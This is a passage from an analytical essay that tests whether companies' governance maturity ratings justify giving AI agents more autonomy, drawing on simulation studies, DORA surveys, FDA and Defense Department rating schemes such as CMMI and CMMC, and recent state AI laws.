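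*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) proposes a model with five levels and 12 areas of governance. Acharya ran 750 simulations across five business scenarios and the five levels, or 30 per combination if evenly spread. Simulated organisations at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1 and completed 32.6% more tasks effectively.

The modeller has to decide how a higher maturity level affects the simulated agents, and the simulation then computes the consequences. The results could be informative if that decision were based on records of real incidents. Acharya's summary names two governance standards as the basis of the model and mentions no such records, so the advantage of the higher levels most likely reflects the simulation's assumptions about them.

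Acharya reports differences between levels of more than two standard deviations. These would be enormous in a study of real companies, but in a simulation the modeller also chooses how much the results vary by chance, and can make almost any difference statistically significant by running the program more times.

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, set out their assumptions in enough detail to check. They invented three hospitals, which began with 4, 10 and 22 agents, and simulated six months under four kinds of governance. Each month, an agent might lose its owner, see too much patient data, receive a malicious instruction or run into one of four other problems. The researchers set the probabilities of these events themselves, along with the share of problems that each kind of governance would detect:

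| Governance | Assumed detection | Runs that reached Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% |
| Register of agents | 85% of duplicate agents, 70% of ownerless ones, little else | 0% |
| General AI risk framework | 25–50% | 0% |
| Their own framework | 78–92% | 18–21% |

Their framework reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. Most of this reduction follows from the table. They assumed that the controls would start at 50% of full strength and reach 97% by the sixth month, averaging 78%. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by this average gives 61% to 72%, and the simulated rates were 62% to 74%. A difference of about this size is expected because the hospitals have more agents in the later months, when the controls work better.

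Prakash and colleagues also tested more frequent problems and faster growth in the number of agents. The framework still reduced incidents by 56% in the worst case. This is a weak test, since more frequent problems raise the number of incidents with or without governance and leave the percentage reduction much the same. Weakening the controls made far more difference. When the controls stalled at 74% of full strength, there were 0.186 incidents per agent per month, compared with 0.111 when they improved as planned.

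Prakash and colleagues' figures imply that stalling would erase about 45% of the benefit, although they conclude that it would erase about 80%. If 0.111 is a 60% reduction, the rate without governance is about 0.28. Stalled controls would lower that rate by 0.09 instead of 0.17.

Another problem with using their maturity levels as evidence is that hospitals at higher levels have fewer incidents partly by definition. A hospital must meet seven targets to reach a level, and one of these is an incident rate of at most 0.10 at Level 2 and 0.02 at Level 4. But unlike many maturity models, theirs measures results, such as how many days staff take to cancel a retired agent's credentials, so the objection from Telukunta and colleagues only partly applies to it.

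Prakash and colleagues call their figures projections and say that no data yet exist from hospitals using the framework. Their simulation may help a hospital see which assumptions matter most, but it provides no independent evidence that better governance prevents incidents.

### AI as an amplifier

The best-known field evidence on organisations and AI comes from DORA, a research group that grew out of Forsgren and Humble's work and now belongs to Google Cloud. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It measured AI adoption by how much people relied on AI, trusted it and turned to it when they had a problem. It then compared people with different levels of adoption in otherwise similar circumstances.

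Respondents who had adopted AI more fully reported that their teams delivered more changes but that delivery was less stable. DORA defines instability as more releases needing immediate repair and more unplanned releases after incidents. It also checked whether AI adoption made instability less harmful, for example by allowing faster repairs, and found no evidence that it did. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the pattern as higher throughput, often with lower stability.

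A year earlier, DORA had found that AI adoption was associated with slightly lower throughput. TechTarget reports that DORA measured outcomes differently in the two years, so it is hard to tell how much actually changed. The link between AI adoption and instability is more convincing because it appeared in both years. It is also the finding closest to the concern of the payment company, which can tolerate slower repairs more easily than broken ones.

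DORA's main conclusion is that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. The researchers tested 15 candidate practices and found seven that made the benefits of AI larger, including strong version control, small batches of work, good internal platforms and a clear policy on AI. In a simple model, where *A* is AI adoption and *P* is the strength of a practice, a result is

$$a + bA + cP + d(A \times P)$$

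Amplification means that *d* is positive, so AI helps more where the practice is stronger. AI could still help organisations with weak practices, but less. To show that it makes them worse off, researchers would need to find that *b* + *dP* is negative when *P* is low. The results therefore give more support to the claim that AI magnifies strengths than to the claim that it magnifies dysfunction.

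This is some of the most favourable evidence for maturity gates from the AI era, because it suggests that an organisation's practices affect what it gets from AI. However, the seven practices form a profile, and DORA didn't test whether a company should reach a set level before using AI. DORA also warns that its findings are comparisons between people and may not show cause and effect. Most importantly, the survey measured how people used AI in their own work, not how much freedom companies gave their agents. DORA described the tools of 2025 as "sophisticated assistants rather than autonomous agents".

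According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI again concludes that AI without good engineering multiplies an organisation's problems, and it describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months. Viktor Farcic, one of the podcast's hosts, suggests a plausible reason why problems multiply. An agent that adds a feature copies the patterns in the existing code, so a project full of unreliable tests will get more of them. If he is right, good engineering would help agents directly, but a customer could check for it by looking at the code and tests instead of the company's rating.

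### Opinions and incident counts

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of real AI agent incidents at companies with high and low governance ratings. The studies and surveys that appear to make this comparison mostly report opinions.

One widely repeated figure is that only 21% of companies have a mature model for governing agents. *Context Engineering* (2026) traces it to a Deloitte survey of 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries. Acharya gives the same figure, and Telukunta and colleagues cite Acharya for "about one in five", so all three papers may be relying on a single survey. The figure describes how executives see their own companies and doesn't show whether companies with a mature model had fewer incidents.

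People can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. DORA cites a study by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed developers by 19%, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Survey answers can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools are unlikely to have become that much less useful, so changing expectations or a different mix of respondents may explain much of the fall.

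Researchers have also tested some ratings of agents against opinion. Naik and colleagues' CLEAR framework combines measures such as cost, reliability and accuracy. Its score correlated at 0.83 with the judgements of 15 people who lead AI deployments in companies, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. CLEAR evidently captures much of what these people look for, but both could miss the same dangers.

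Telukunta and colleagues examined publicly documented failures of agents in production and classified 82% of them as involving more than one of their four layers. Their classification is useful for deciding which controls to test but, like OWASP's list of incidents, it can't provide an incident rate. They also scored 35 public deployments on their maturity scale. All 35 fell in the lowest band, so the researchers couldn't test whether greater maturity prevents failures.

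A proper comparison would need a lot of agents. Suppose highly rated companies have half as many serious incidents per agent as poorly rated ones, and researchers follow equal numbers of agents in both groups. If they expect *μ* incidents in the poorly rated group, they expect *μ*/2 in the other. For independent rare events, the variance of each count equals its mean, so the difference between the counts has a variance of 1.5*μ*. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, researchers need an expected difference of about 2.8 standard deviations:

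$$\frac{\mu/2}{\sqrt{1.5\mu}} = 2.8, \quad \text{so} \quad \mu \approx 47$$

If each agent averaged one serious incident every 1,000 months, this would require tracking about 3,900 agents in each group for a year. The number would be higher if incidents clustered in a few companies. A regulator or a large insurer could collect that much data, but it would have to allow for incidents that companies fail to notice.

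## What happened when governments gave latitude by organisational rating

Until someone collects such data, the nearest guide is experience with older schemes. Since the late 1980s, American agencies have assessed organisations to decide what they may do. Four of their schemes are similar enough to a maturity gate to be worth comparing. Two belong to the Defense Department and two to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

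| Scheme | What assessors examine | Who assesses | What a good result could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier selection by CMM or CMMI level | A contractor's software processes | Government evaluators at first, later appraisers whom the contractor hires | A better chance of a defence contract |
| Software Precertification pilot, 2017–2022 | A medical software company's culture and processes | FDA staff | Lighter review of each product |
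| Voluntary Improvement Program, piloted from 2018 | A medical device factory's processes | CMMI appraisers whom the manufacturer pays | Faster decisions on manufacturing changes |
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, from 2020 | A contractor's protection of sensitive information | The contractor, an accredited company or the government | Eligibility for certain defence contracts |

### Defence contracts and the missing guarantee

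Some of the Pentagon's buyers soon turned CMM levels into entry requirements. In 1999 its head of acquisition, Jacques Gansler, set Level 3 or an equivalent as the goal for software contractors on the largest programmes. A contractor that fell short could still get the work if the programme manager approved its plan to address its weaknesses. A similar exception would let the payment company's agent work at night if the company could explain how it would make up for the practices it lacked.

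By 2005 the department had noticed a gap between what people expected of a maturity level and what the department observed. Defense AT&L's *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (2007) describes a summit that the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) held in September 2005 on the use of CMMI in buying. Part of the problem was that buyers had little training in what the ratings meant. The article also mentions misrepresentation of the benefits of a level and doubts about the integrity of appraisals.

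A 2007 NDIA briefing lists the problems, including disagreement about what Levels 4 and 5 required and "CMMI misuse in source selection". The problem that matters most for agents is doubt about whether a supplier's new projects would use the processes appraisers had seen on its existing ones. A contract usually starts a new project, perhaps with a new team and a tight schedule. The payment company's first unsupervised agent would also be new, so even an accurate rating would describe work done under different conditions.

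The Software Engineering Institute tightened its rules in response. It limited how long a rating lasts and required any organisation that claimed a level in a proposal or advertisement to have the result posted publicly. According to *CMMI Update for Acquirers* (2007), people who wanted to lead appraisals now also had to take oral exams.

Buyers also got a 40-page guidebook, *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts* (2007), which warns that high ratings alone do not guarantee success. SEI's *The Value of High Maturity to the Customer* explains that the guidebook was written because an appraisal ends in a single number, which can mislead a buyer comparing suppliers. The guidebook tells buyers how to collect better information and manage the risks of complex systems that nobody has built before. The institute that invented the levels was therefore advising customers to examine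 what lay behind a rating, much as Humphrey and Curtis had done in 1991.

None of these documents gives failure rates. The department might have done worse if it had ignored the levels, which seem, from the Air Force's contract data, to have been some help in predicting cost and schedule. ISACA still publishes a handbook for federal buyers who write CMMI requirements into contracts, so the practice has also survived.

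Misplaced trust is also easier to correct in a defence contract than in an agent's permissions. The buyer can follow a project for years and step in when it goes wrong, but an agent given too much autonomy because of its owner's rating could destroy the payment records before anyone checked.

### Software Precertification

The FDA normally reviews medical software one product at a time, under a 1976 law suited to products that rarely change. In July 2017 it began a pilot to test whether it could assess a company and then review each of that company's products less closely. A maturity gate applies the same idea to AI agents. According to the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the pilot was based on the premise that companies which apply suitable processes consistently and rigorously produce safe and effective software.

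FDA staff appraised companies on 12 elements, including leadership, configuration management and attention to patient safety. They then took applications the agency had already decided and asked whether a summary of the company's appraisal could have replaced some of the documents. Later, companies with new products volunteered to have the ordinary review compared with a "mock" application built from the appraisal and a shorter review.

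Every product still went through the ordinary review, so the pilot produced no evidence about whether the lighter treatment would have let unsafe products through.

It did find that reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company had passed, provided nobody expected them to check further, or with a detailed report that they read alongside the product. Summaries with a moderate amount of detail "prompted more questions than they answered". A customer who learns that the payment company is at Level 3 is in a similar position, because they are left with questions about the kill switch that they can't answer from the level alone.

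The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Most of its reasons were legal or practical:

- A federal law on paperwork requires approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more organisations, so the FDA admitted only nine companies.
- It could hold formal trials only with "De Novo" applications, a route for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk, and few suitable products came up.
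- Any special conditions it set for a pilot company's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from companies it had never appraised.
- It could not demand information beyond what existing law required, and the companies volunteered information in forms that were hard to compare.
- It had not fixed its criteria before the first appraisals, so the results were too vague to support decisions.

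A legislature could remove most of these obstacles, and the FDA asked for new powers. The end of the pilot therefore doesn't prove that rating organisations is ineffective.

The FDA also found that an organisational appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of the particular device for all moderate-risk products. This conclusion is harder for supporters of gates to explain away. Device reviews were especially valuable for high-risk and novel devices, and the agency was not ready to say even which low-risk devices an appraisal would be enough for. These conclusions were the judgement of experienced reviewers and not a measurement of harm, but the reviewers had tried to use the appraisals for the same purpose as a gate.

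The FDA thought appraisals could shorten reviews by covering the processes a company uses for all its products. By the same reasoning, a customer might examine the payment company's logging and version control once for all its agents, but still insist on seeing what the repair agent does to payment records.

In the appraisals, FDA staff learned more from measured results than from written procedures alone. They gathered 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, such as defects, security and rollbacks (returning to an earlier version after a bad release). *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes a commentator named Thompson, who thought the agency wanted to understand quality beyond what product testing can show. A test covers only the situations somebody thought to include, which is a good reason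 to keep some form of organisational assessment.

### The Voluntary Improvement Program

The FDA's other experiment used CMMI itself. The agency first asked companies and the Defense Department what had gone wrong with CMMI, and CMMI Institute's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results* reports their answers. When an organisation needed a set level to get a benefit, the level became another compliance requirement, and the organisation adopted practices it could not sustain. Rigorous appraisals also diverted effort from improvement to producing documents for the appraisers.

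The pilot that began in January 2018 therefore required no maturity level. Factories needed a good compliance record to qualify, and they had to pay for a yearly appraisal and share performance figures every quarter. Appraisers covered 11 of CMMI's 25 practice areas and spent most of their time with the people who did the work. The FDA withheld the appraisal questions so that factories could not prepare for them. Factories prepared anyway at first, as they would for an audit, and the appraisers needed about a day to win their trust.

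In return, the FDA stopped routine inspections of these factories and promised faster decisions on manufacturing changes to devices that need its most demanding form of approval. A manufacturer normally has to notify the agency 30 days before such a change. By June 2019 the pilot had 46 active sites, and the FDA had received 98 of these notices from them. It reviewed 66% of the notices in under five business days, averaging 3.1 days. The average for all 98 was seven business days, so the remaining third must have averaged about 15.

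According to the institute's report, faster decisions let 882 high-risk patients get treatment sooner, and one site quadrupled its production capacity. Of 236 people surveyed after appraisals, 85% said the method was of direct value to product quality. The report also lists improvements in "quality performance" of 11% to 46%, but sites chose their own metrics, so the range is hard to interpret.

Most of these figures came from the participants or from the CMMI Institute, which managed the pilot. The factories paid the institute's appraisers. The number of patients also measures the benefit of a quick decision, and the FDA might have helped just as many by speeding up its decisions on notices from unappraised manufacturers. Likewise, an unsupervised agent would repair servers faster at night whether or not the company's maturity level was a good reason to allow it. A gate is justified only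 if the organisations that pass it are safer to trust than those that don't.

The best evidence on that point comes from five inspections, none of which found a violation. Two were routine visits that went ahead because of an internal mix-up, and the FDA made the other three after signs of a possible safety problem. Those three are more encouraging because the inspectors had a reason to suspect a problem. However, by the same calculation as for an agent's clean record, five clean inspections are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 45%. The factories also had good records before they joined the pilot, which had no comparison group, so they might have passed without any appraisal.

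FDA rules require manufacturers to have a system for correcting and preventing faults. The appraisal data suggested that companies used it more to demonstrate compliance than to solve problems, which inspections had not brought out. This supports the sceptics' complaint about paperwork, although the evidence came from maturity appraisals. The appraisers learned little from two practice areas that closely matched rules FDA inspectors already enforced. All of the first six sites met level 2 in both areas, so the pilot raised the standard there to level 3.

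The permanent programme is more cautious than the pilot. FDA no longer promises to skip routine inspections and says only that it may consider appraisal results when it plans them (*Fostering Medical Device Improvement*, 2023). It aims to review quality improvements within 10 calendar days and the transfer of production to another factory within 25. It can suspend a site's benefits if the site gives misleading information or misses a quarterly check-in by more than 60 days without explanation. The programme issues no rating or certificate.

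Participants can also send shorter applications, which leave out general descriptions of how the company approves changes or controls its suppliers. The appraisal covers those, but the manufacturer still summarises the tests it ran on the particular change. The FDA had divided the evidence in much the same way in the Precertification report. A customer of the payment company could do likewise by accepting an appraisal as evidence of how the company manages versions, while still asking for the results of the latest rollback drill.

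Evidence about the permanent programme still consists mainly of opinions. Craven (2025), in *MedCon*, reports a 2024 survey in which 95% of 362 respondents said that the appraisal had identified ways to improve product quality. A product manager at ISACA, which runs the appraisals, presented the results. A manager at the device maker Fisher & Paykel Healthcare praised the programme for sending the same lead appraiser for six years, because the appraiser had come to understand the business. Such familiarity is an advantage when the aim is improvement, but it would be a worry if the appraiser's verdict determined what the company's agents could do.

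### Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) comes closest to a true maturity gate, because a contractor without the required level can't win certain contracts, but the Pentagon removed the maturity requirements before enforcing them.

Defence contractors hold a lot of unclassified but sensitive information, such as technical drawings. As Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) explains, the department had relied on bidders to state that they met its security requirements, and it verified this only in some cases. The first version of CMMC, published in January 2020, would have replaced these statements with outside certification at five levels. Each level combined a number of security practices with a test of how firmly the company had built them into its work:

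| Level in 2020 | Security practices | What the company had to do with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Perform them |
| 2 | 72 | Set policies and document the practices |
| 3 | 130 | Maintain a plan and provide resources |
| 4 | 156 | Review whether the practices work |
| 5 | 171 | Standardise and improve them across the organisation |

The last column closely follows CMMI. In November 2021 the department dropped everything in that column, cut the five levels to three and removed the security practices unique to CMMC, to make the scheme simpler and cheaper, especially for small companies. The remaining requirements come from existing security standards, according to the regulation's text in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, Level 2 has 110 and Level 3 adds 24 more.

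Despite its name, CMMC is now a set of three checklists. Contractors at Level 2 must control who can log in and must record what users do, but no assessor ranks how mature their management is. The payment company's equivalent would be a list of controls for unsupervised agents and a stricter list for agents that can access payment records.

The department planned to enforce CMMC in phases. The first began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that under the second, from 10 November 2026, contractors would have needed a Level 2 certification from an accredited outside assessor to win contracts that called for one. The department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026.

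Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (the title uses the administration's new name for the department). *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), by the law firm Troutman, reports that officials also had to remove requirements for outside certification from current contracts and invitations to bid. Contractors must still meet the underlying security standard and report cyber incidents.

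By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the pause. People who had found certification expensive had more reason to respond, so the responses are weak evidence of whether it improved security. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department is relying on self-assessments and government-led evaluations in the meantime. Davies wanted a more dynamic scheme that depends less on point-in-time assessments. That concern applies even more strongly to agents, which can change overnight.

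Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. The security company Hive Systems studied 997 of the responses, and its *CMMC Pause* still described the second phase as paused. The Pentagon has therefore never made outside certification a general condition of this work, and nobody knows whether doing so would have reduced information theft.

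### Self-reported scores and checked ones

CMMC provides evidence about what happens when organisations score themselves to win permissions. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it fails to meet, so its score can fall to −203. It needs at least 88 points, or 80% of the maximum, for even a conditional pass at Level 2.

The average score that contractors reported in surveys by the compliance company CyberSheath rose from −25 in 2022 to −12 in 2024, +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some of this rise is probably real, because companies had years to prepare for certification. But only 63% of contractors in the latest survey reported using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be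 Accurate* adds that confidence in the scores' accuracy fell by 24 percentage points even as the scores reached a record. Even if every score is accurate, the average is 37 points short of a conditional pass.

Court cases show how far a contractor's own score can be from the truth. The contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 points in 2021. A consultant told it in 2022 that its score was really −142, but it corrected the figure only in 2023, after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the Justice Department's claims. *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, by the software company Kiteworks, describes another settlement, of $507,144 in June 2026, after a government audit found a contractor's security far weaker than its score implied. Prosecutors choose cases with large gaps, so these cases can't be used to estimate the typical gap.

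A survey reported by MeriTalk gives a rough idea of how contractors usually fare. Among those that had been through an outside assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt, and 97% had used a consultant or service provider to prepare. More than a third therefore failed the first time, although few companies would pay for an assessment they expected to fail. These contractors were also assessed before the deadline, so they may have been better prepared than other contractors.

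Outside assessors need checking too. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process for verifying that the scheme's accreditation body authorised only assessment companies that met all the requirements. Without one, the department could not be sure that the assessors were qualified. A maturity gate for agents would also need supervision of its assessors, which would add to its cost.

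The cost of certification would fall hardest on small companies, as it did under CMMC. If the payment company had 30 staff, it might spend more on certification than its repair agent saves in a year. It could then give up the agent, or run it without telling anyone. A defence contractor that stops bidding also stops receiving sensitive information, but a company that skips certification could still set up an agent, because all it needs is an account at an AI company.

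### Current AI rules

No major AI law yet works like CMMC. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The heaviest duties depend on size and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither law gives a developer with an excellent framework more freedom than one whose framework barely complies.

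Illinois has gone further towards appraisal with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Outsiders will examine the organisation as well as its models, but the law does not turn the results into maturity levels that allow some developers to do more than others. All three state laws are aimed at companies that build frontier models, so they would not govern what the payment company may let its agent do.

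In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that directly addresses companies like the payment company. The framework advises organisations to assess the risks of each use, based on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether people can reverse its actions. They should then limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data to match those risks, and make named people accountable for it. Under this advice, the payment company might let its agent restart web servers at night but still require an engineer to approve any change to payment records, whatever the company's maturity level.
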